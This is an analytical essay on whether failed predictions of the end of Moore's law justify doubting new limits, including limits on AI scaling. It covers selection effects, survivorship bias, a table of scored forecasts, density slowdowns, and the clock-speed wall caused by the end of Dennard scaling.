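# Do Predicted Technology Walls Always Fall? Selection Effects in the Argument from Moore's Law

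## The argument that predicted walls always fall

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles regularly, at first every year and later about every two years. People inside and outside the chip industry have predicted many times that this trend would hit a wall, and enough of them were wrong that others now cite the failed predictions as a reason to doubt new ones. People also use this argument to answer those who expect limits on AI scaling, which means improving AI models by using more computing power, more data and larger models.

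G. Dan Hutcheson, a chip-industry analyst, states the argument bluntly. In 1996, he and his father argued in Scientific American that Moore's law would continue. Looking back on that article in Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated*, he likens belief in a coming wall to a conspiracy theory, because nothing can disprove it to the believers, and he gives his personal record on Moore's law as 38:0. His comments are undated, but a reference to what has not happened "after 21 years" places them around 2017. He doesn't explain what the 38 are. They could be his own forecasts or other people's forecasts that he disputed, and these would differ in strength as evidence.

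Peter Lee of Microsoft Research joked to Cross, in *Double, double, toil and trouble*, a 2016 survey for The Economist, that the number of people predicting the death of Moore's law doubles every two years. The joke was already old, and McLellan (2016), in *The Economist on the End of Moore's Law*, greeted it as a good one he had forgotten. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes a version from Mark Bohr of Intel, that the end is always ten years away and still is. Bohr's line mocks forecasters who keep moving the date. Lee's joke is a weaker argument than it sounds, because we would also expect the number of doubters to grow if the end really were getting closer.

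Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the argument about AI at more length in a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He said that at every stage of scaling, there were arguments for why it would stop. One, which he linked to the linguist Noam Chomsky, was that models could learn syntax but never meaning. Another was that they could write coherent sentences but not coherent paragraphs. The objections current in 2024 were that usable data would run out or was too poor, and that models cannot reason. Each time, he said, researchers either found a way around the obstacle or discovered that more scaling overcame it. He had started out assuming that the experts were right and he was wrong.

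Amodei acknowledged that he had little other support for this argument. "We have nothing but inductive inference", he said, to show that the next two years will resemble the last ten. He suggested a possible mechanism, which he called pure speculation, that language contains patterns ranging from common and simple to rare and complex, and larger networks learn more of the rare ones. Asked what might stop the trend, he named a shortage of data, which he would bet against, and the possibility that larger models stop improving for a reason nobody understands. He runs a company whose plans depend on scaling, and he was recalling the objections from memory, so there are limits to what his list can prove.

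### What Moore claimed in 1965 and 1975

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. A voltage on one part, the gate, lets current flow between two others, and the on and off states represent the 1s and 0s that computers use. The roboticist Brooks explains in *The End of Moore's Law* that manufacturers make transistors by a process close to printing. They project patterns of light onto a thin wafer of silicon while gases deposit material or etch it away, and then they cut the wafer into chips. To fit twice as many components into the same area, they must shrink each one to about 71% of its former length and width, because 0.71 × 0.71 is roughly half.

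The industry makes that shrink in steps called chip generations, or technology nodes. Each node is named for a size in nanometres (billionths of a metre), but the name no longer matches any measured feature. On the "5 nm" generation, according to The Chip Letter, neighbouring gates are 48 nanometres apart. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Cross counts over 5 billion on an Intel chip from 2014, which is about 21 doublings in 43 years.

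Moore's law began as a claim about cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965), then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, noted that putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of silicon and packaging over more of them but also raises the share of faulty chips. At any date, therefore, some number of components per chip makes each component cheapest. In 1965 that number was about 50. It had been doubling every year, and Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. He was extrapolating from very little data. Computer History Museum's *1965* counts five points behind the line, and Brooks notes that the point for 1959 is a single component, from before integrated circuits existed. The prediction held for the decade.

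Ten years later, Moore (1975) broke the trend into its causes in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. The number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or about 640 together. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", much of which consisted of removing wasted space from the design. But the newest memory chips had hardly any wasted space left, and he thought cleverness could contribute another factor of four at most. He therefore expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

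Moore himself predicted that annual doubling would end, and he was right, but it ended sooner than he expected. He later admitted in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore, 1995) that the slope changed at once instead of after five years, because the memory chips he had counted on to keep up the old pace never reached the market.

### Walls, physical limits and slowdowns

In this debate, a wall is a specific obstacle that someone predicts will stop or sharply slow an improving trend. The wavelength of light was one such obstacle. In *Keynote Transcript*, Moore (2003) recalled thinking that one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre, or a couple of wavelengths of visible light) was about the narrowest line anyone would ever print. When the industry moved to ultraviolet light, he expected the limit to be a quarter of a micron. By 2003, factories were producing chips at 90 nanometres,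 less than a tenth of a micron.

A physical limit is a bound set by nature that no manufacturing process can get past. For chips, it is the size of the atom. Brooks compares a digital circuit to a table that either has a pile of sand on it or does not. One can keep halving the pile and still tell whether there is sand on the table, until the pile is a single grain. A limit like this guarantees that the trend will end but does not determine when. In Microsoft's *The end of Moore's law?*, company researcher Karin Strauss says that people have forecast the end countless times and that there is no denying a physical limit, though technologists disagree about how close engineering can get to it.

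People who count failed predictions can easily confuse a claim that a trend has ended with a claim that it will end eventually. A 2005 news report was titled *Moore's Law is dead, says Gordon Moore*, but Moore said that exponential growth cannot continue forever, that the size of atoms is a fundamental barrier, and that there were another 10 to 20 years to go. Anyone who relied on the headline would count this as a failed prediction by Moore.

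A trend can also fall short of expectations without hitting a wall or a limit. In September 2022 Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, called Moore's law dead, and Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, called it alive and well. The Chip Letter reports that Gelsinger later said the number of transistors was doubling closer to every three years. Over ten years, doubling every three years multiplies the number by about 10, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32. Forecasts of a complete stop were therefore wrong, as were plans that assumed doubling every two years.

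### The premises

Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. Past end-predictions, meaning public claims that a trend will stop by some stated or implied date, were wrong.
2. A record of wrong predictions is good evidence about the next one.
3. What engineers overcame before, they can overcome again, at a price someone will pay.

The conclusion is that the new prediction is probably wrong too.

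Anyone can list past predictions of an end, note what each forecaster said would stop and when, and check whether they were wrong. Hutcheson gives a score without the list, and Amodei gives a short list without dates. The check is harder than it looks because "the end of Moore's law" may refer to the number of transistors, their speed or their cost. Moore complained that by 1995 the name covered almost anything in the industry that made a straight line on semi-logarithmic paper.

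The second premise concerns inference, and it could fail even if the optimists have the history right. Past failures are a good reason to doubt a new forecaster who reasons as the old ones did, for example by considering only known techniques, but a much weaker reason to doubt one who has a new kind of evidence. A run of failed forecasts is also compatible with the trend ending. If a trend is going to end in 2040, every forecast of an earlier end will fail, however careful the reasoning behind it. Some defenders go further and use the length of the run to estimate how much longer the trend will last. One example is the Lindy rule, a rule of thumb that a trend of unknown cause will last about as long again as it already has.

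Only the claim that engineers can do it again is about the technology. Without it, the record might show only that forecasters are bad at predicting dates. Hutcheson supports the claim with evidence about spending. His 1996 article mentioned two new Intel factories, at $1.1 billion and $1.3 billion, and noted that people took such prices as a sign that formidable barriers were close. He writes in Chip History that the industry now spends ten times as much and there is still no economic barrier. Similar figures worried Moore more. A piece of production equipment had cost about $12,000 in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million, and he had come to think that finance would set the pace of progress. Amodei offers technical evidence. Some past models seemed to be levelling off because of numerical instability in the calculations, and they improved again once researchers fixed it.

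The conclusion has a strong version, that predicted walls always fall, and a modest version, that they usually do. The modest version puts the burden of proof on anyone who doubts that a wall will fall. One counterexample refutes the strong version, and The Economist (2023) describes one, a "power wall" of wasted current and excess heat at which chip speeds stalled while transistor counts kept rising. Hutcheson's phrase "a wall that has never appeared" sounds like the strong version, but his 1996 article discussed what would follow *when* the cost of storing a bit began to rise for good. Amodei plainly holds the modest version. He called the matter "still" quite uncertain and said only that he would bet against most proposed limits.

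The modest version is much harder to refute. Moore's 1975 paper is a good model of what a doubter would have to show. He split the trend into its sources, measured each one, and found one that was nearly used up, rather than arguing that chips were getting difficult to make, which was always true. Amodei's own picture of scaling leaves room for the same kind of argument about AI. He compares network size, training time and data to three ingredients in a chemical reaction, which stops if any one runs out.

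### Which cases get counted

All of this assumes that the remembered cases are a fair sample, and that assumption can fail in a well-known way. During the Second World War, the mathematician Abraham Wald worked in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, estimating how dangerous a hit was to an aircraft. His data on hits came only from aircraft that had returned. His colleague W. Allen Wallis wrote that the military was inclined to protect the parts where returning planes showed the most hits. Wald reasoned that hits on the most vulnerable parts were scarce on those planes because aircraft hit there tended not to come back. Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* finds very little evidence for the best parts of the popular story, in which Wald overrules the generals about where to put the armour, but the core of the story is sound.

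*A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), a reprint of Wald's wartime memoranda, gives an example in which 400 planes go out and 380 return, 320 with no hits and 60 with between one and five. The returned planes alone can't show how often a hit is fatal, because every damaged plane among them landed. Wald assumed that enemy fire had downed the missing 20 and that each hit was as dangerous as the last, and estimated that any given hit had about a 15% chance of being fatal.

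This kind of distortion is called a selection effect. It arises when the cases we see have passed through a filter related to the outcome. Survivorship bias is the selection effect that arises when we count only the cases that lasted. The reference class is the set of cases from which we calculate a rate, and Wald's figures show how much the rate depends on that set. Of all the planes sent out, 95% came back. Of the 80 planes that were hit, 60 came back, or 75%. Of the hit planes that could be inspected on the ground, 100% had come back. All three figures are correct, but a pilot who wants to know his chances of returning after being hit needs the 75% figure.

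Moore's law is famous because it lasted. A trend that stops soon after the first warning leaves no long run of mistaken warnings or jokes about them, so a success rate taken from famous trends is biased toward those that lasted. A fair comparison would include every technology that faced a predicted wall, including the ones few people remember. Amodei's list has the same weakness, since it consists mostly of objections that scaling outlived, recounted by someone who had worked on scaling for ten years. Researchers whose approaches stalled also heard objections, and some of their critics were presumably right.

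## The failed predictions of the end of Moore's law

To score a prediction, we need to know which quantity is supposed to stop improving, when, why, and how much of a slowdown counts as an end. Most remarks about the end of Moore's law leave out at least one of these. Even a bet can end without a winner. Chris Mack, a specialist in lithography (the printing step of chipmaking), once bet his Lotus sports car on the future of extreme ultraviolet light, a printing method that was years behind schedule. The bet ended in a draw, according to the note about him in *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, his 2015 essay in IEEE Spectrum for the law's fiftieth anniversary.

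Density, the number of transistors per unit of chip area, is the natural quantity to check first because many of the best-known doubts were about how small a transistor could get.

Robert Colwell's 2013 forecast is one of the best specified. He had managed the design of a Pentium-class processor at Intel and was directing the microsystems group at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Merritt (2013), in *Moore's Law Dead by 2022, Expert Says*, reported that Colwell picked 2020 as the earliest date for the law's death, would accept 2022, and expected the end at the 7 nm or 5 nm generation. Merritt defined the law as doubling the number of transistors on the same piece of silicon every two years. Doubling now takes longer than that, so by this definition Colwell was right, and the law may have ended before his dates. He was wrong if "dead" means that density stops growing, because manufacturers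 went through both generations and kept increasing it.

Dick Pountain, a computing columnist, has assessed his own forecast twice. In *The Limits of Computing* (Byte, 1998), written in 1997, he predicted limits on transistor size and clock speed by 2010. When he later put the article online, features had shrunk to about 35 nanometres, and he was proud to have got the order of magnitude right. In *End of Moore's Law (Again)*, a column written in 2020, Pountain (2021) recalls predicting that the curve would flatten below 100 nanometres. Intel's newest plant was by then making "10 nm" chips, so he put his error at one order of magnitude, which he said "almost counts as a win".

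The prediction's tenfold error in length is a hundredfold error in area, or between six and seven doublings, which take about 13 years at the standard pace. The name "10 nm" overstates how far the industry had shrunk its features, so the true error is somewhat smaller, but the curve had not flattened by 2010.

Tuomi's critical history *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) claims that an order-of-magnitude mistake about the ultimate limit would shift the date by a few months at most. That can't be right, because a tenfold error in the number of transistors is more than three doublings, which take about five years even at one every 18 months. His broader observation holds up better. Under exponential growth any physical limit is only a few generations ahead, so it is always easy to predict that the end is near, and writers who speculated about it often put it "about a decade" away.

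Other doubts are too vague to score. The 1996 article by Hutcheson and his father answered a question that, as Chip History quotes it, was "once more being asked in some quarters", because factories were expensive and transistor densities were close to their theoretical limits. It is not clear who was asking or when they thought progress would stop. Moore's own 1993 warning can't be scored either, because it was conditional. Hutcheson (2023), in *Finding meaning in Gordon Moore's passing*, says Moore described limits on the thickness of the gate oxide, the insulating layer beneath a transistor's gate, that would stop the industry at a quarter of a micron unless engineers overcame them. Engineers did overcome them, but the warning would have been correct either way.

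Some forecasts were about a manufacturing method, not the law itself. Mollick (2006), in a history of how the law became established, reports that the industry expected photolithography, printing with light, to stop being useful by the mid-1980s, so some firms developed expensive replacements. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) traces a prediction of its end to 1977 and notes that manufacturers were still using it in 2014.

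The international industry roadmap of 2001 was more careful. It predicted, in a passage quoted by Tuomi, that within 10 to 15 years "most of the known technological capabilities will approach or have reached their limits". It still assumed that Moore's law would remain a good guide, perhaps at a slower pace. In 2015, within that period, Mack described chipmakers printing their finest features in two passes because the wavelength of their light was too long to print them in one, and the shorter-wavelength replacement was late.

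| Forecast | What would end, and when | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip firms, around 1980 | Printing chips with light, by the mid-1980s | Wrong | Manufacturers were still doing it in 2014 |
| Gordon Moore, 1975 | Doubling every year, by about 1980 | Partly right | He got the new two-year pace right, but the change came almost at once |
| Gordon Moore, 1993 | Shrinking, at a quarter of a micron, unless engineers solved the oxide problem | Unscorable | No date, and the condition covers both outcomes |
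| Doubters answered in Scientific American, 1996 | Progress in general, soon | Unscorable | No named forecaster, date or threshold |
| Pountain, 1997 | Shrinking, below 100 nm, by 2010 | Wrong | Manufacturers had reached about 35 nm by then |
| Industry roadmap, 2001 | The usefulness of most known techniques, by 2011 to 2016 | Right | Chipmakers needed workarounds by 2015, though "approach" is a loose word |
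| Robert Colwell, 2013 | Doubling of density every two years, by 2020 to 2022 | Partly right | Density still grows, but more slowly than that |

These forecasts are examples, not a representative sample, so the table can't be used to estimate a failure rate. The table does suggest that "they were all wrong" lumps together several kinds of claim. The two forecasts marked wrong were both that something specific would stop by a certain date, and it didn't. The forecasts that hold up best were about a slower pace or the exhaustion of a particular technique.

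### Density kept growing, but more slowly

In *Measuring Moore's Law* (2018), the economist Kenneth Flamm finds that a new technology node arrived about every three years from the 1970s to the mid-1990s, and about every two years after that. He writes that the two-year cycle "definitively ended in 2014", with the 14 nm node. When he was writing, Intel expected to sell its first 10 nm processors no earlier than late 2018, nearly four years after the 14 nm node. Intel had built its marketing around the two-year cycle, which it called "tick-tock", and it acknowledged the end of that model in its 2016 annual report.

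The fast period had specific causes. American chipmakers set up a shared roadmap in the early 1990s to introduce new nodes faster, and it became international later in the decade. Intel was also catching up. It had left the memory business in 1985, and by 1991 it was adopting new nodes three years after the memory makers. It then moved to a new node every two years while the rest of the industry took three, and drew level by 1997. Anyone who takes the years from 1995 to 2014 as the law's normal pace is therefore treating its fastest period as typical.

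Even in those years, density did not double every two years on Intel's own figures. A full shrink should halve the area of a transistor. According to numbers Intel gave shareholders in 2015, which Flamm uses, the average area per transistor fell by only 38% at each node from 130 nm to 22 nm, mainly because the wiring in processors grew more complex. If the numbers are accurate, density rose by a factor of about 1.6 per node. Over the five steps between roughly 2002 and 2012, it rose by a factor of about 11, compared with 32 for five full doublings. A factor of 11 in ten years is a doubling about every 2.9 years.

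This is a problem for both sides. People who declared Moore's law dead in 2015 or 2022 were announcing the end of a pace that, by this measure, Intel's processors had not kept for more than a decade. Defenders who cited those same years as proof that the law still held were relying on the names and launch dates of nodes, or on the total number of transistors on a chip, which also grows when chips get larger.

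*Silicon-based Josephson junction field-effect transistors enabling cryogenic logic and quantum technologies (2025)* puts the break later. In its short history of chip scaling, density kept doubling every two years until 2017, although the 14 nm and 10 nm generations took longer to develop. This can be consistent with Flamm's dates if the later nodes increased density by more than usual, offsetting the longer wait. The date also depends on whose nodes one counts. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, was reportedly making "10 nm" chips in volume by early 2017, but Flamm notes that many in the industry believed they were only half a node ahead of Intel's previous generation.

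The latest estimate of the current pace seems to be Gelsinger's, that a doubling takes closer to three years. The Chip Letter notes that he was still promising two years in his slides only a few months earlier. No measured series for 2025 or 2026 appears to have replaced his estimate, and technical writing from those years deals more with possible sources of further gains.

According to *CMOS 2.0* (2025), since the 20 nm generation chipmakers have relied on redesigning transistors and circuit layouts together. One such change saves space by putting the electrical contact directly above the working part of the gate instead of beside it. Moore would have recognised this as "cleverness", the source of growth that he thought in 1975 was nearly used up. It has lasted far longer than he expected, but it still works by removing waste, and *CMOS 2.0* concludes that the industry now needs other ways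 to scale.

Paolo Gargini, who chairs the current international roadmap, expects lithography to reach its limit around 2029, The Chip Letter reports, after which stacking transistors in layers will be the only way to raise density. This is a good forecast for our purposes because it includes a quantity, a date and a mechanism. If it comes true but stacking keeps density growing, people will probably still remember it as a failed prediction.

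### Which forecasts people retell

Failed predictions of the end of Moore's law have become part of the industry's humour. Hutcheson joked in *Electrochemical Society Interface* (2005) that Moore's wall stands in Santa Clara outside Intel's Robert Noyce building, engraved with the names of people who made career-limiting predictions of the law's end. Pountain wrote in 2005 that predicting the end had become a rite of passage for technology journalists, a remark he republished in *Less Is Moore* (2012). By 2020 he was calling it a mug's game. He added that the number of transistors on a chip "must have grown at least 100-fold" in the eleven years since his last column on the subject. That is more growth than Moore's law predicts, since doubling every two years gives a factor of about 45 over eleven years, and doubling every three years gives about 13.

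Optimistic forecasts have also failed, though there are no comparable jokes about them. Semiconductor Engineering lists several alongside the failed predictions of the end of Moore's law. In 2002 Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, expected processors with 10 billion transistors running at 30 gigahertz by 2010, but clock speeds came nowhere near that. The industry roadmap projected that memory would take up 94% of chip area by 2014. Mack recalls that extreme ultraviolet printing was due as early as 2004, but it had still not arrived in 2015. Flamm adds that chipmakers expected to use larger silicon wafers, 450 millimetres across, at the 22 nm node. Intel adopted that node in 2012 without them, and by 2017 it was uncertain whether they would ever come.

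People also forget correct forecasts, especially narrow ones. An editorial from the trade publisher MicroDesign Resources (1998) predicted that new techniques would keep Moore's law on track for another ten years, at a high cost, which was right by Flamm's dates. It also correctly identified the gate oxide as a problem and suggested replacing it with a different insulator. It wrongly predicted that 0.13-micron features would force a switch from lenses to mirrors in printing, but chipmakers were still using deep ultraviolet light more than a decade after they had passed that size. A forecast like this is useful to an engineer, but it doesn't make a good story and can't be used to show that doubters are always wrong.

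Hutcheson argues that the pessimists were wrong because they relied too much on known facts and left out inventions that nobody had made yet. He also says that optimists extrapolate and so cannot foresee real barriers. His explanation of the pessimists' errors fits the failed forecasts about optical lithography. It fits Colwell's forecast less well, because the pace slowed despite new inventions.

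The late-1990s roadmap of the American industry association coloured in red the problems that had no agreed solution. MIT Technology Review's *Chips Go Nano* reported a lot of red after 2003, beyond the 100-nanometre barrier. A long-range plan normally includes such problems, but outsiders could easily read the red as an announcement that progress would stop.

In his 2023 article, Hutcheson sees no harm in engineers arguing over such "red brick walls", provided that the argument stays inside the industry. He says that imec, a large Belgian chip-research centre, began announcing the end of Moore's law in the 2010s, but changed its position when people soon asked why anyone needed a research organisation if innovation was stopping. Imec may well have changed its mind because the technology improved. *Are gate-all-around 2D CFETs the optimal architecture for the A2 node* (2026) cites a magazine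 article from the same year called "The Next 15 Years of Moore's Law, According to Imec". Hutcheson advises insiders who hear a colleague call the law dead to ask, "So you're saying you've stopped innovating?" If the industry takes this advice, it will publish fewer predictions of the law's end than its engineers privately believe.

On the other hand, Hutcheson thinks some people declare the law dead to get attention, and he mentions a YouTube channel called "Moore's Law Is Dead" with 156,000 subscribers. If he is right, crude predictions of the law's end are overrepresented in the public record relative to careful warnings, and the crude ones are the most likely to fail.

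The remedy would be to collect forecasts systematically and grade them all, including those that came true and those that predicted continued growth. Dan Luu's *Futurist predictions* does this for general futurists, and gives Ray Kurzweil, who relies heavily on exponential trends, an accuracy of 7%. No one seems to have done the same for predictions about the end of Moore's law. The closest thing may be a survey mentioned in the Computer History Museum's *Moore's Law@50*, in which only a quarter of semiconductor business leaders believed that the law would continue for the foreseeable future. The survey at least covered a group of informed people at one time instead of picking out the memorable ones. It doesn't settle much, because "the foreseeable future" has no date and each respondent could have had a different version of the law in mind.

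### What counts as Moore's law

Mollick argues that Moore's law looks like one accurate prediction because people kept redefining it. In 1965 it described the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost. By the early 1980s it had become a rule about memory chips, which were the densest chips available. Later, people also applied it to microprocessors, which are less dense, and measured them by total transistors or by speed. After 1975 the official doubling time was only roughly two years, so people took the industry's actual pace to be the law. For memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, Mollick measured a doubling time of about 26 months.

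The data supporting Moore's law were also selective. Moore's 1975 chart has no chips from 1965 to 1968, and he later explained that no product of those years came close to the potential limit. This was reasonable because he wanted to trace the frontier of what was possible. Robert Noyce, his co-founder at Intel, reprinted the chart in two widely read magazine articles in 1977 without that explanation, and readers saw an unbroken trend. Mollick says that the missing chips would have fallen below the line. Mack points out that the 1975 memory chip that seemed to confirm Moore's original forecast of 65,000 components had about 32,000. The chip was only one doubling short, but people who strictly judged predictions of the law's end tended to count Moore's forecast as correct.

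Tuomi takes this to the extreme, arguing that the law has no end in sight because it never accurately described the industry. That goes too far, since the memory chips Mollick studied followed a steady exponential for almost two decades. But if the law has always been loose enough to fit whatever happened, no prediction of its end could have come true, and the failure of those predictions reflects how loosely people used the term "Moore's law".

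Mack's essay gives the most useful account of the changes, because he had himself made what he calls "grand pronouncements" about the end at lithography conferences. He divides the history into three overlapping phases:

- **Moore's Law 1.0** was "scaling up", putting more components on each chip, and the early microprocessors are his example.
- **Moore's Law 2.0** was "scaling down", making transistors smaller and cheaper even when the number on a chip stayed the same. It had come to dominate by the early 1990s, when the industry began naming its generations after feature sizes instead of memory capacities.
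- **Moore's Law 3.0**, which he saw beginning in 2015, would bring things like sensors and tiny mechanical parts together with ordinary circuits on one chip.

Mack thought the second phase might be close to its end, since he expected cost per transistor to stop falling soon. He is enthusiastic about the third phase but admits that it lacks the predictable road map of the earlier ones. Adding a camera sensor to a chip might make money this year, but there is no guarantee that adding something else will make more money next year. So on his account, the third phase is still called Moore's law even though it lacks the steady doubling that the name originally referred to.

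Writers still stretch the name "Moore's law" to cover new trends. *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003), published in Semiconductor Digest, warned that the law was in danger of losing its meaning and proposed restating it in terms of learning curves. *Chips in the Flatland* (2026), a review of chips made from materials a few atoms thick, states that Moore's law "no longer governs" modern transistor scaling, but still measures the new materials against it. The first such processor had 115 transistors in 2017, so doubling every two years would give about 1,840 by 2025, and the review finds the actual trend comparable. That comparison rests on three processors, fewer than the five data points Moore had.

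Hutcheson answers those who insist on a strict two-year interval by noting that Moore himself changed the interval in 1975, and "if it changed once, it might have changed multiple times". This is a fair point, because Moore estimated two years from the evidence of the time, and his argument doesn't require that number. But Moore announced the slower pace before it arrived and gave his reasons, so the new rate was a forecast that could fail. Gelsinger's three-year figure came after the slowdown, and a revision made afterwards keeps the law's name but predicts nothing. If any rate of growth counts, "Moore's law continues" means only that chips are still improving, which few serious doubters have denied.

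A better defence of changing the measure is that buyers always wanted faster, cheaper and more capable machines, rather than transistors for their own sake. If they keep getting such machines, it makes little difference to them which part of the industry supplies the gains. Hutcheson says that outsiders have always understood the law to mean innovation in semiconductors. Carver Mead, the Caltech engineer who coined the name, said in 2015 that the law was about people's belief in the future and their willingness to work for it.

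Nvidia provides the strongest evidence for this view. Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, reported in 2023 that the performance of a single Nvidia chip at running trained AI models had risen more than 1,000-fold in a decade. Better manufacturing processes had contributed only a factor of 2.5, and the remaining factor of about 400 came from design. A customer who concluded in 2013 that the end of Moore's law would soon stop improvements in computing for this task would have been badly wrong.

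However, the defence concedes what the doubters said about density, and it replaces a trend that has a long record with one that has a short record and different causes. According to The Chip Letter, storing numbers in a shorter form gave Nvidia one of its largest gains, more than six times what manufacturing contributed. Engineers can shorten a 32-bit number to 16 bits and then to 8, but they have few such steps left. The Chip Letter allows that gains like this may be one-offs, though it expects other parts of computer design to supply more. A forecaster who counts those gains as Moore's law can fairly say that the law still holds, but cannot use sixty years of shrinking transistors as evidence that the gains will continue.

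## A prediction that came true: clock speeds stopped rising

A processor works in step with an electrical signal that switches on and off at a steady rate, and its circuits complete one small stage of work in each cycle. The clock speed is the number of cycles per second, in megahertz (MHz, millions) or gigahertz (GHz, billions). Gruener, in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*, traces the clock speed of Intel's chips from 5 MHz in 1979 to 3.8 GHz in 2004, an increase of more than 750 times, or a doubling about every 2.6 years. Then the rise almost stopped. Engineers had identified the cause years earlier, so clock speed is the clearest counterexample to the claim that predicted walls always fall.

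### Why faster chips ran hotter

Each time a circuit switches, it moves a small amount of electric charge, and the energy this takes ends up as heat. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly

P = C V² f

where C is the capacitance (how much charge the circuits hold per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed. Doubling the clock speed doubles the power, but halving the voltage cuts it to a quarter, so lower voltages can pay for faster clocks.

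Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* that if engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and lower its voltage by the same factor, it runs faster with no rise in power per unit of chip area. Engineers call this rule Dennard scaling. The team built a transistor with an insulating layer one-fifth as thick as a larger one's, and found that its electrical behaviour matched the larger one's once they had divided voltage and current by five.

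The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) sets out the arithmetic for one generation, in which transistors shrink to 0.7 of their old length and width. The last column shows what happens if engineers raise the clock speed as usual but keep the voltage the same.

| Change in one generation | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | × 2 | × 2 |
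| Capacitance of each transistor | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Power per unit area | × 1 | × 2 |

At a fixed voltage, five generations would make each square centimetre of chip give off about 32 times as much heat.

Chipmakers also raised clock speeds faster than smaller transistors alone allowed. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, reports that clock speed roughly doubled each generation because designers split the work into shorter stages, which left less to do in each cycle. When clock speed doubles instead of rising by a factor of 1.4, power per unit area rises by about 40% per generation even if the voltage falls on schedule. Horowitz and colleagues found that it had risen 30-fold since the mid-1980s.

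From the 130 nm generation onward, the supply voltage fell slowly or not at all. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is switched off. The leak grows exponentially as engineers lower the threshold voltage at which the transistor turns on, because it depends on the heat energy of the electrons, which does not shrink with the transistor. Once designers could not lower the threshold any further, cutting the supply voltage would have made the transistors slower.

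*Trends and Challenges in VLSI Technology Scaling Towards 100nm*, a slide deck by an Intel engineer (Rusu, 2001), estimated how fast leakage would grow. For a hot processor of fixed size, it put leakage at 3% of total power at the 0.25-micron generation, 9% at 0.18, 26% at 0.13 and 56% at 0.1. Anyone who had read the 1974 paper closely should have expected leakage to grow, because Dennard and colleagues had noted that the current below the threshold does not scale, and that designers of chips for room temperature would have to accept this.

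### Gelsinger's warning

Patrick Gelsinger, then chief technology officer of Intel's architecture group, presented the problem at the industry's main circuits conference in February 2001. He began *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001) by dividing the previous decade's 50-fold rise in clock speed into a factor of about 13 from better manufacturing and about 4 from design. The design gains were requiring disproportionately more chip area. He cited a rule from his colleague Fred Pollack that a new processor design took up twice the area of the old one, when both were made with the same process, but delivered only 1.4 times the performance.

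He then asked how much power processors would need if the trends of the past 30 years continued. Under those trends, transistor counts and clock speeds would double and chip area would grow 14% every two years, while voltage would fall only "meagerly". He concluded that the power would be too large for any practical use, so "business as usual" could not go on.

The paper's text has no figures for heat per unit area. The comparisons that made the warning famous come from the talk and a press briefing. IT World Canada's *Intel sees a roadblock ahead* quotes him as saying that with current design methods, chips would by 2010 have "thermal densities that are greater than a nuclear reactor". The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* extends the comparison to the surface of the sun by 2015, again if chips stay on their current design path. He added that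 he didn't think anyone knew how to cool a 5,000-watt chip.

Zhirnov (2003) reused the chart in a talk. Its scale runs from 1 to 10,000 watts per square centimetre, with marks for a hot plate, a nuclear reactor, a rocket nozzle and the sun. An Intel server processor described in Collins (2003) was well down this scale, giving off 130 watts from 310 square millimetres, or about 42 watts per square centimetre.

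Gelsinger described a chip as hot as a reactor to show that the trends could not all continue together, so the fact that no such chip appeared doesn't count against him.

He also forecast that transistor counts would keep growing. He thought Moore's law was safe for at least a decade and that the processor of 2010 would have a billion transistors. Counts did keep growing, and his figure was a little low. An Intel press deck for the same conference in 2009 lists a server processor with 2.3 billion transistors and eight cores (complete processors sharing one chip).

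He proposed four ways to keep improving performance without a matching rise in power:

- Special-purpose circuits for particular tasks, which do those tasks with less power than general-purpose logic.
- Several processors on one chip, which he expected to give nearly proportional gains on server work such as processing transactions.
- Multithreading, which lets a processor work on a second task while the first waits for data. He estimated that it would add less than 10% to maximum power and more than 30% to throughput.
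- Larger on-chip memories, since memory uses about a tenth as much power as logic.

The industry adopted all four. At the time, though, some of his audience took his warning as one more prediction of doom. The Register's *Chip designers vow to cool overheating Gelsinger* (2001) called his remarks "dystopian hyperbole" and reported that presenters from Sun and IBM had made fun of them. The Sun talk was largely about how its designers had minimised power, so the presenters were mocking his wording, or Intel, more than the problem.

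### Intel's plans for 10 GHz and beyond

The paper in which Gelsinger warned about power ends by wrongly forecasting that the processor of 2010 would run at 20 to 30 GHz. He presented this as a successor to a 1989 forecast by him and others at Intel that the processor of 2000 would have 50 million transistors and run at over 250 MHz. The transistor count was about right, since the Pentium 4 had 42 million, but the speed was far too low, as processors were already running at about 1 GHz. Intel could reasonably have concluded from this record that its clock forecasts were too low.

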